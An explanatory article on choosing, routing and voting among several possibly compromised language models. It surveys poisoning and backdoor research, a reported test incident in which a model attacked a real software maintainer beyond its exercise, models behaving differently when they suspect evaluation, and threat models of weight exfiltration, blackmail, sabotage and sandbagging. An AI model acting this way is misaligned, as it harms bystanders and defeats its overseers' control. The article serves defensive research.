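# Deploying several AI models when some may be compromised: selection, routing and aggregation

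## The deployer's problem and the ways a model can be compromised

Organisations that build on artificial intelligence can usually choose among several large language models, which are programs that write text or computer code in reply to a request. They rent some models from a provider over the internet and download others, called open-weight models, to run on their own machines. The weights are a model's learned numbers. The organisation that uses a model, called the deployer, seldom trained it and knows little about what went into it. Some of the available models may be compromised, meaning that they may act against the deployer's interests because somebody tampered with them or because their training went wrong. A deployer that cannot tell which models are compromised can still limit the harm by choosing which models to use, which requests to send to each, how many models answer the same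 request, and when to reject every answer.

Suppose a software firm has five models, each of which can write code and review code from elsewhere. The firm has reason to suspect that one of them is compromised but doesn't know which. The five models are its pool. The size of the pool is n and the number of compromised models in it is f, so here n = 5 and f = 1. Most failures are easy to fix. For example, a model writes a clumsy function, the tests fail, and an engineer rewrites it. A more serious failure is a login routine that also accepts a password only an attacker knows, passes its tests, goes into the product and reaches every customer. A compromised model can cause this by writing the routine or by approving someone else's tampered routine in review.

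The firm could have ended up with a compromised model because the training data was poisoned, someone planted a backdoor, the model became misaligned during training, or the provider silently serves a different model from the one the firm chose.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Poisoning is the corruption of a model by harmful examples planted in its training data. The attacker needs no access to the model, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents and hope that a crawler picks them up. The effect can be broad, such as a general drop in quality, or very narrow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls work by Schuster and colleagues, who used a handful of crafted files to steer a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions and could aim the effect at one repository (a single project's store of code). A model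 poisoned in this way would still write sound code for everyone except the target.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoning is one way to plant it. A developer's employee could also train it in directly, as could anyone who alters an open-weight model and republishes it. The trigger lets the attacker control when the model misbehaves. It may be an odd string that the attacker slips into a bug report, or something as ordinary as a customer's name.

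Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models took about as many documents to poison as smaller ones, even though the poison made up a smaller share of their training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250: the models wrote coherently until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish after it. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training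 that adapts a finished model. There the backdoor made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to commercial models. Gibberish may be easier to teach than a subtle flaw in code, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In one setting, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier the same year, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that poisoning is hard in practice, because developers filter their data and later stages of training can overwrite what an attacker planted earlier. The 250-document result is consistent with both points, but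 it means that a large volume of training data is little protection in itself, since an attacker needs to get only a small number of documents past the filters.

More recent tests of coding models have examined whether the code changes with the customer. Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026), written for the security company Hirundo, reports that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app when the request named a US defence contractor than when it named a Chinese one. The gap vanished after Hirundo altered the weights. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes more than 2,800 trials that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one, with testers posing as developers for contractors in different countries.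 According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the Chinese models produced significantly more vulnerable code for users who appeared to be from the US government.

Both testers have an interest in the result, since Hirundo publishes its own modified version of the model and Booz Allen is a defence contractor. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the anoni.net community, had found no independent replication of Hirundo's test by 1 November. *SecDrift* (2026) found that naming the customer's industry had no significant effect on the security of the code, but it did not vary the country. If the gap is real, it could be an unplanned by-product of the training text. Whether anyone planned it hardly matters to the firm with five models,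 which would in effect have a backdoor triggered by its own nationality.

### Misalignment and substitution

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer and deployer did not intend. The cause is flawed training, such as rewarding the wrong thing, rather than outside interference. There may be no fixed trigger for a tester to look for.

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed odd data transfers leaving its systems during a routine evaluation, according to its *Incident Report*. One of the models under test was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose task was a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model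 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, then replayed the moment before the attack in simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task instead of answering a question,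 it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section to the notes that read DO NOT ATTACK reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would do harm.

The original test was deliberately permissive, so the rate of nine in 43 is a poor guide to everyday coding work. AISI set the goal, but nobody intended a readiness to attack a bystander to reach it. Still, the firm clearly cannot settle its problem by asking each of the five models how it would behave, and the figure of six out of seven gives reason to doubt that f = 1.

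The fourth way is substitution, which can happen even if the model the firm chose has no flaw. A provider that sells access over the internet can serve a different model under the same name, possibly a cheaper one or one that an intruder has altered. The firm's earlier test results then apply to a model it no longer uses. The firm may also believe it has five models when two of the names lead to the same one.

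The name of a downloaded model can also be misleading. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. The committees examined the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The uses included customer assistance and coding projects, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026).

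The joint report is a political document. Two Republican chairmen sponsored it, the House Select Committee on China announced it in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), and it relies partly on classified briefings that outsiders cannot check. It is decent evidence that American firms use these models widely and have trouble keeping track of them. Its headline security finding is only a possibility, that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

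### The trouble with picking the top scorer

Most deployers choose a model by running the candidates on a set of test tasks and taking the one with the highest average score. This is a sensible way to judge ordinary quality, but it doesn't guard against the worst case.

Let a be the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to an ordinary request, and b the probability that it does so when the request contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share p of the test requests, the model's expected score is

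score = (1 − p)a + pb.

A test set that the attacker has not touched will almost always have p = 0, so a model's score equals a and does not depend on b. If the compromised model in the firm's pool has a = 0.86 and b = 0, and the four sound ones have a between 0.79 and 0.84, the compromised model gets the highest score. Even if the trigger appeared in one request in 10,000, that score would fall only to about 0.8599, and a test of 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of containing no trigger. In use, though, an attacker who can get text in front of the model decides when the trigger appears, and will save it for the request where failure would harm the firm most.

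Nor is a high a some lucky accident for the attacker. A backdoor is worth planting only in a model that people will use, so the attacker wants good scores as much as the developer does. When Souly and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on a model with a backdoor from fine-tuning, it performed about as well as one without. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, put the worry more sharply: a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards body NIST approved and that turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency. (The precedent is imperfect. The cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007, so the design did not fool everyone.)

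Uncompromised models make mistakes too, so a flaw that an attacker causes, such as a weak login routine, can look like an ordinary error. In an early study that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites, Pearce and colleagues found exploitable vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot assistant wrote for security-sensitive scenarios.

The firm's exposure, w, is the probability that a given task goes to a compromised model. If the firm sends every task to the top-scoring model, w is either 0 or 1, and the firm can't tell which from the scores.

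### What the adversary knows and what the deployer can see

How well any arrangement works depends on what the attacker knows about it. An attacker who knows which models are in the pool can work out which ones are worth attacking, and how many. If the firm takes a majority vote of all five models, an attacker who already controls one needs two more. An attacker who also knows the selection rule can exploit it by tuning a model for the benchmark the firm relies on, or by wording a request so that it is routed to the compromised model.

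A random draw is easier to keep secret than the pool of models or the rule for choosing among them. The firm can pick a model on its own server after a request arrives, so an attacker who knows everything else can only guess which model will answer. That protection disappears if the replies reveal which model wrote them before the damage is done, or if the attacker can resubmit the same request until it reaches the model they want. It is prudent to assume, as cryptographers have long done with their own systems, that the attacker knows the pool and the rule, and that only the draw is secret.

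When a model is misaligned, the adversary is the model itself, and it may recognise a test from information in its input. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. They also suspect that Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, behaved better partly because it noticed that it might be under evaluation.

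The deployer may see only the text that a model returns. With that text it can compare answers, run code and count votes, but it can't always find a planted flaw, even with unlimited effort. Kalai and colleagues point to results showing that some vulnerabilities in long programs, and some secret messages in pictures, are provably undetectable from the output alone. They illustrate this with three generated images of a horse in a meadow, one of which encodes a credit card number, though nobody can tell which by eye.

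Output probabilities can help a deployer who can read them. A language model builds its output from small units called tokens and assigns each a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. In the horse example, the model that hid the number assigned its own image a far higher probability than the other two models did, so the deployer could pick out the suspicious image without decoding anything.

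A deployer with access to the weights can do more. By running the model itself, it can compute the probabilities, study the model's internals and rule out a silent swap by the provider, but it cannot simply read the model's hidden behaviours from the weights. Deployers often have different levels of access to the models in a pool. If the firm rents three of its models as text-only services and runs the other two itself, a method that requires probabilities from every model can use only the two that the firm runs.

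### Five operations

Within these limits the firm can do five things, alone or in combination. It can admit models selectively, keeping some of the five out of the pool. Only this can lower f, but dropping a sound model by mistake raises the compromised share from one in five to one in four. It can also randomise, drawing a model afresh for each task. If each model is equally likely to be drawn, the exposure w is f/n = 1/5, whereas under the top-score rule it was 0 or 1.

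The firm can route requests, using a component called a router that reads each request and selects which model answers it. The router could, for example, never send login code to a model the firm distrusts. The firm can also replicate a request, sending it to several models and passing their answers to a combiner, which turns them into one answer. The combiner may be a simple vote or another model. Finally, the firm can abstain, returning no answer when the models do not agree enough. An engineer would then write the login routine by hand, which is slow but probably worth it for that one routine.

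## When using several models lowers the risk and when it raises it

Using all five models can make the firm much safer than using one, or much less safe, depending on how many compromised models it takes to do the harm. Suppose for now that each model has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If the firm gives all five the password to its customer database, any one of them could leak it. The chance that at least one is compromised is

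1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%,

compared with 5% for a single model. Suppose instead that the five models vote on whether a login routine is safe to release, and that a bad routine passes only if three compromised models approve it. The chance that three or more are compromised is about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of the risk of trusting one model.

Both figures assume that the models are compromised independently. If a shared flaw compromised either all five models or none, each risk would be 5%. This correlation would make the leak much less likely and the bad vote about forty times more likely.

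### The danger function

*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, a post on an AI-safety forum, compares running many copies of the model the deployer trusts most with running a mixture of different models. The post is about scheming, in which a misaligned model hides its aims and works against the deployer, but the argument also applies to other kinds of compromise. Copies of one model are probably all sound or all compromised. The post quotes the AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who contrasts this with Google, where probably less than 1% of employees are spies. Many corporate security techniques work when only a few employees are hostile but fail when the whole workforce may be hostile at once.

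The better policy depends on the danger function, which gives the probability of catastrophe for each possible share of compromised models. If the function is convex, it gets steeper as the share grows, so most of the danger comes from a pool that is almost entirely compromised, and mixing helps by making such a pool unlikely. If the function is concave, it is steepest at the start, so a few compromised models create most of the danger and the deployer should stay with copies of its most trusted model. The function can also be linear, as in the post's example of a single critical decision made by a randomly chosen model, where the probability of catastrophe equals the compromised share.

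A simple formula covers all three shapes:

d(x) = c·x^η.

In this model, the probability of catastrophe is c·x^η, where x is the share of models that are compromised and c is the probability when all of them are. The risk curve is convex when η is above 1, straight when η is 1 and concave when η is below 1. If half the models are compromised, the probability is an eighth of c when η = 3 and about 71% of c when η = 0.5.

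Correlation enters the model through a shared cause, such as a corrupted data set that every developer used. The cause is present with probability p. When it is present, each model is compromised unless it happens to deviate, which it does with probability ε, independently of the others. When the cause is absent, each model is sound unless it deviates, again with probability ε. In a large pool the compromised share is therefore close to 1 − ε with the cause and close to ε without it, so

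risk = p·c·(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)·c·ε^η.

At ε = 0 the models behave like copies of one another, and with p = 0.2 and c = 1 the risk is 0.20 whatever the value of η. If η = 3, some deviation lowers the risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum at (1 − ε)/ε = ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(η − 1)), which here equals 2, so ε = 1/3. The risk there is 0.2 × (2/3)³ + 0.8 × (1/3)³ = 0.089, less than half the risk with copies, and further deviation raises it again. If η = 0.5, even a little deviation raises the risk, which at ε = 0.1 is already 0.2 × 0.949 + 0.8 × 0.316 = 0.44.

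The model is flawed because raising ε not only weakens the correlation between the AI models but also changes the average share that are compromised, which is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. With p = 0.2, the average rises from 0.2 for copies to 0.4 at the supposed optimum. A pool of copies with a 40% chance of being compromised would have a risk of 0.40, so weaker correlation lowered the risk from 0.40 to 0.089, and the formula understates its benefit. In the concave example, the average rose to 0.26, which accounts for 0.06 of the increase in risk. When p is above one half, raising ε lowers the average, so the formula makes weaker correlation look better than it is. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.5, raising ε from 0 to 0.4 lowers the risk from 0.90 to 0.76, even though the danger is concave.

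### Holding the average fixed

A cleaner comparison keeps each model's probability of being compromised fixed and changes only the correlation between failures. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. So if danger is a convex function of the share of models compromised, spreading that share further towards its extremes without changing its average can raise the risk but never lower it. Under perfect correlation the share is always 0 or 1, which is the widest possible spread, so perfect correlation is the worst case. If danger is concave, the inequality reverses and perfect correlation is the best case.

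The firm that knows exactly one of its five models is compromised could pick one model at random and use it for everything. The compromised share is then 1 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0, so the risk is 0.20 when c = 1. If the firm instead spreads the work evenly over all five models, the share is always 0.2, and the risk is 0.2³ = 0.008 for η = 3, 0.20 for η = 1 and 0.2^0.5 ≈ 0.45 for η = 0.5. The average compromised share is 0.2 in both cases.

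Real models will differ in how likely they are to be compromised. *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* (Yin and Zhu, 2016) gives a new proof of two known theorems that cover this case. For convex danger, the risk is highest when the failures nest, meaning that whenever one model is compromised, every less trustworthy model is too. The risk is lowest when no two models are ever compromised together.

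Under a majority vote, danger is neither convex nor concave in the number of compromised models, because it stays at zero up to two and jumps at the third. The table gives the chance of harm for four patterns of failure, all with the same 5% chance of each model being compromised.

| Pattern of failure | One compromised model is enough | Harm needs three of five | Harm needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
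| Never two at once | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 22.6% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| Exactly three or none | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 |
| All five or none | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The third row is the worst case for the vote, worse than perfect correlation. It describes an attacker who knows the voting rule and compromises only the three models needed to control the result.

### The argument that one honest model is enough

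*The Case for Mixed Deployment* concludes that danger is convex on the whole, mainly because an honest minority could do a lot to prevent a catastrophe. An honest model could point out a backdoor trigger in code that the others had passed as safe, or reveal the signals that compromised models use to coordinate. If the others deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous abilities, an honest model's full effort would show the deployer what models of that kind can do. Even if two models accused each other and neither could prove its case, the deployer would learn that it probably had a compromised model. The post also notes that compromised models from different developers may have incompatible goals and trouble coordinating, but it leaves this out of its calculations, which makes them conservative.

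Its worked example has ten models, one more trusted than the other nine. There is a 20% chance that all ten are compromised and a 20% chance that none is. In the remaining 60%, the models fail independently, the trusted one with probability 10% and each of the others with probability 20%. Using only the trusted model gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. With η = 5, the best mixture assigns about 19% of the deployment to the trusted model and divides the rest equally among the others, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 20%.

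The mixture does this even though it raises the average compromised share from 26% to about 31%. If the danger rose linearly with that share, the mixture would be the worse choice. No mixture can bring the risk below 20%, because when all ten models are compromised there is no honest one to include. The risk of all the models being compromised together may be large in practice, given how many of the models in the AISI replay shared the same failing.

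Most of the mechanisms on the list work only if the deployer can check what the honest model reports. If it reports a backdoor trigger, an engineer can type the trigger in and see what happens. But a general warning that the code looks suspicious gives the engineer nothing specific to test, and a compromised model can produce the same warning about good code. Kalai and colleagues also point out that some planted flaws are provably undetectable from the output, which limits what an honest reviewer can find. The argument for using several models is therefore strong for reviewing a login routine with an ordinary flaw, but weak for judging a business plan.

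In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a different argument for mixing models, which doesn't need any of them to be honest. They study a user who consults several differently misaligned models. The key condition is that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's own. For instance, if one adviser favours expensive suppliers and another favours cheap ones, a user who hears both might still choose well. The argument fits models with differing commercial biases better than it fits a backdoored model, because the backdoor's owner may want something that no other model's aims would offset.

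### Harms that need only one model

The same post lists ways a compromised minority of models could cause a catastrophe on its own. A model could copy its weights to an outside server, leak secrets, use private information for blackmail, poison later models' training data, sabotage research or insert vulnerabilities into code. The post presents leaks, sabotage and blackmail as the strongest objections to mixing models and expresses hope that deployers can control them at reasonable cost.

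A reader commenting on *The Case for Mixed Deployment* works through a numerical example of the first of these harms. Suppose a deployer's only model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 30% chance of getting its weights out. The overall risk is 15%. Now suppose the deployer instead uses several models, and a misaligned one is certain to take half the actions. If each opportunity to get its weights out has the same small, independent chance of success, halving the opportunities gives a risk of 1 − √0.7 = 16.3%, which is higher than with one model. The commenter suspects that halving them would reduce the risk even less in practice, but still supports mixed deployment because a sound model might catch the misaligned one.

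The calculation applies to any harm that needs only one success in many attempts. If a compromised model does a share x of N tasks and each gives it a chance h of success, its total chance of causing the harm is 1 − (1 − h)^(Nx), which is concave in x for any h between 0 and 1. When the total chance is small, the curve is almost straight, so mixing equally trustworthy models does little to raise or lower the risk.

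Using several models most clearly raises the risk when they handle secrets. In a draft security textbook, Schneider (2007) calls replication "antithetical to confidentiality" because more copies give an attacker more opportunities. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar problem in chains of language models, where each model's small chance of repeating a secret adds up as the chain gets longer.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data leaks when models work together. It tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, with the models working either alone or as a coordinator and its workers. The final answer leaked private data in 43.2% of the single-model runs and 27.2% of the multi-model runs, so the multi-model setup would look safer to anyone checking only the answers. But in 68.8% of runs, the messages between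 models contained private data that the recipients did not need. Counting final answers, messages and shared memory together, data leaked in 68.9% of runs. The study excluded attacks on the models' training and counted needless internal sharing as a leak, so its total measures the opportunity a compromised model would have, rather than damage done.

Dividing the work among several models may do little to prevent poisoning. If one compromised model out of five writes a fifth of the training examples for the firm's next model, it can easily supply more than the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Reducing its share to a tenth wouldn't help if that still came to more than 250 documents.

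Using several models can raise or lower the risk in code, depending on the task. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, distinguish tasks that depend on the weakest contributor from tasks that depend on everyone's total effort. Writing a program can be the first type, since the most careless programmer can introduce the vulnerability, while testing it may be the second. Adding people makes the first type less reliable and the second more reliable, so they conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. For the firm, this suggests having one well-trusted model write the login routine and all five look for flaws in it. If each of the five wrote a part instead, one compromised model would be enough to ruin the whole routine.

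### Models that influence one another

When models read each other's answers, one compromised model can change what the uncompromised ones do. The danger function then depends on how the uncompromised models respond, and experiments have found several shapes for it.

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had twelve copies of a small Llama model decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The copies met in pairs, remembered their last five encounters and had instructions that rewarded agreement. The researchers then replaced some copies with agents that always chose to dismiss. With two, four and five such agents, the remaining honest copies dismissed the alert with an average probability of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68, an increase of two to three percentage points per additional adversary. Dismissing this borderline alert was not clearly wrong, so the figures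 show how far the group can drift on an open question rather than how often it makes serious errors.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found a threshold instead in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated networks of 10,000 agents, with behaviour taken from four language models. The agents had already settled on one of two words, but a committed group kept using the other. The researchers measured how large this group had to be to convert the population in half of the runs. On the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. Earlier work without a network structure put the threshold anywhere from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. A danger function that depends only on the compromised share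 leaves out this effect of position. One compromised model that passes messages among the other four could matter more than two with few connections.

The curve also depends on which harm the deployer counts. In the simulations of *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the group's average opinion by at most 0.15, but it cut the share of groups that reached agreement from 100% to zero for Llama and from 91.4% to 9.9% for Mistral. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) likewise reports that groups with malicious members mostly failed by not reaching a decision, rather than by reaching a corrupted one. Requiring agreement before releasing code may thus protect a firm well against one bad model's approval, but make it easy for that model to block a release. The protection is worth that risk for a login routine, since an engineer can step in, but it may not be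 for an automatic system that has to respond to an intrusion within seconds.

A small minority can sometimes do more than obstruct. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that a single agent could take over a network if it was both very stubborn and persuasive, though adding benign agents made this harder. A larger group alone may improve security only slightly. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) found that attacks became only slightly less successful when groups grew from 5 agents to 20 and a fifth of the agents in one group remained malicious. Using a greater variety of underlying models also improved security.

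### Changing the shape of the curve

The deployer has some control over how many models an attacker needs to compromise. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. Any one of them can keep the service running, so a fire or a flood would have to strike all 13 sites to stop it. But if an attacker could corrupt the whole set by breaking into one server, the extra servers would only add ways in. A deployer therefore has to consider each harm separately.

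In its standard form, secret sharing divides a key among several servers so that an attacker who breaks into only a few learns nothing about it, while a larger number of pieces restores it. Language models can't take full advantage of this, because a model usually has to read a text to work on it. A firm can give each model a different part of a confidential document, but *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) shows that an adversary can combine answers that look harmless individually and infer what none of them disclosed. Splitting the document still helps against a single compromised model that sees only its own part.

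Whether adding guards makes a nuclear site safer can depend heavily on how their effectiveness is assumed to change with their number. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could reduce security, partly because each new guard might be working for the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also makes it possible to require two people for every critical action, so that one insider can't cause a catastrophe alone. Sagan had also assumed that guards slack off as their numbers grow, with each extra guard subtracting 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, which makes a force of six useless. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, and six guards were no longer useless. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some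 from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

A company that deploys language models can run such exercises cheaply. The commenter who calculated the 15% break-even suggests giving a defending team two models, either of which may be misaligned, and measuring how much useful code the team can produce while keeping backdoors out. The company could extend this by planting one, then two, then three deliberately compromised models in a test copy of its own system and counting the flaws that get through.

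## How independent the failures of different models are

How much a majority vote protects the firm depends on where real models lie between failing independently and all failing together. Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same question long before language models, and what they found was discouraging.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. The method works well only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently, using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an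 interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Having programmers at different universities didn't help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both. One such fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and some programmers remembered only one. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, and they warned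 that the result might not extend to other programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write, run and correct code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They produced 69 programs from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

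Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Why separate programs fail together

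Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never influenced one another. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

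The first term is what independence predicts, and the variance is the excess. It vanishes only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.41. The average failure rate is 5%, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, nearly seven times as high. A majority of five versions fails on 3.3% of inputs, compared with 0.12% if failures were independent and 5% for a single version.

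These averages assume that inputs arrive in their usual proportions. An attacker who can choose the input will choose a hard one, and on the hard inputs in this example, a majority vote of five models fails a third of the time.

Deliberate differences between the versions can reduce the excess. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extension of the model to two development methods, A and B, with separate difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B. The probability that both versions fail becomes E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), and the covariance can be negative. If A fails on 9% of one half of the inputs and 1% of the other half, while B does the reverse, each fails 5% of the time but both fail only 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A deployer therefore benefits from models that tend to fail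 on different inputs, but a different name or developer is only a rough sign that they do.

### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

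When models err, they can easily agree more often than random choice among the wrong options would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to share a mistake. Agreement on wrong answers is still a problem for voting, since a tempting wrong answer can win a majority whatever made it tempting.

The same year, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a similarity measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

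κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own output probabilities. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than they would if they were independent. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and this bias remained after the analysis controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. If the firm asks a similar model to review its login code, the reviewer may well approve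 mistakes it would have made itself.

Models also tend to fail together when writing code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, particularly on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. But the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, so the best models may not always fail most alike. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, whatever the output.

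A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Some reported correlations are less alarming than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. But an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction, so three excellent forecasters working separately would also show a high correlation.

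### The effective number of models

Correlation makes a pool behave like a smaller one. If every model has the same error rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of n models' errors varies as much as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. At ρ = 0.5, the firm's five models count as 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more helps very little, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

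Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. With independent models of the same quality, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs.

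"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. Two thirds of the items had medium or high disagreement among the annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap, which means a deployer can't find the inputs that are hard for models by looking for inputs that people find hard.

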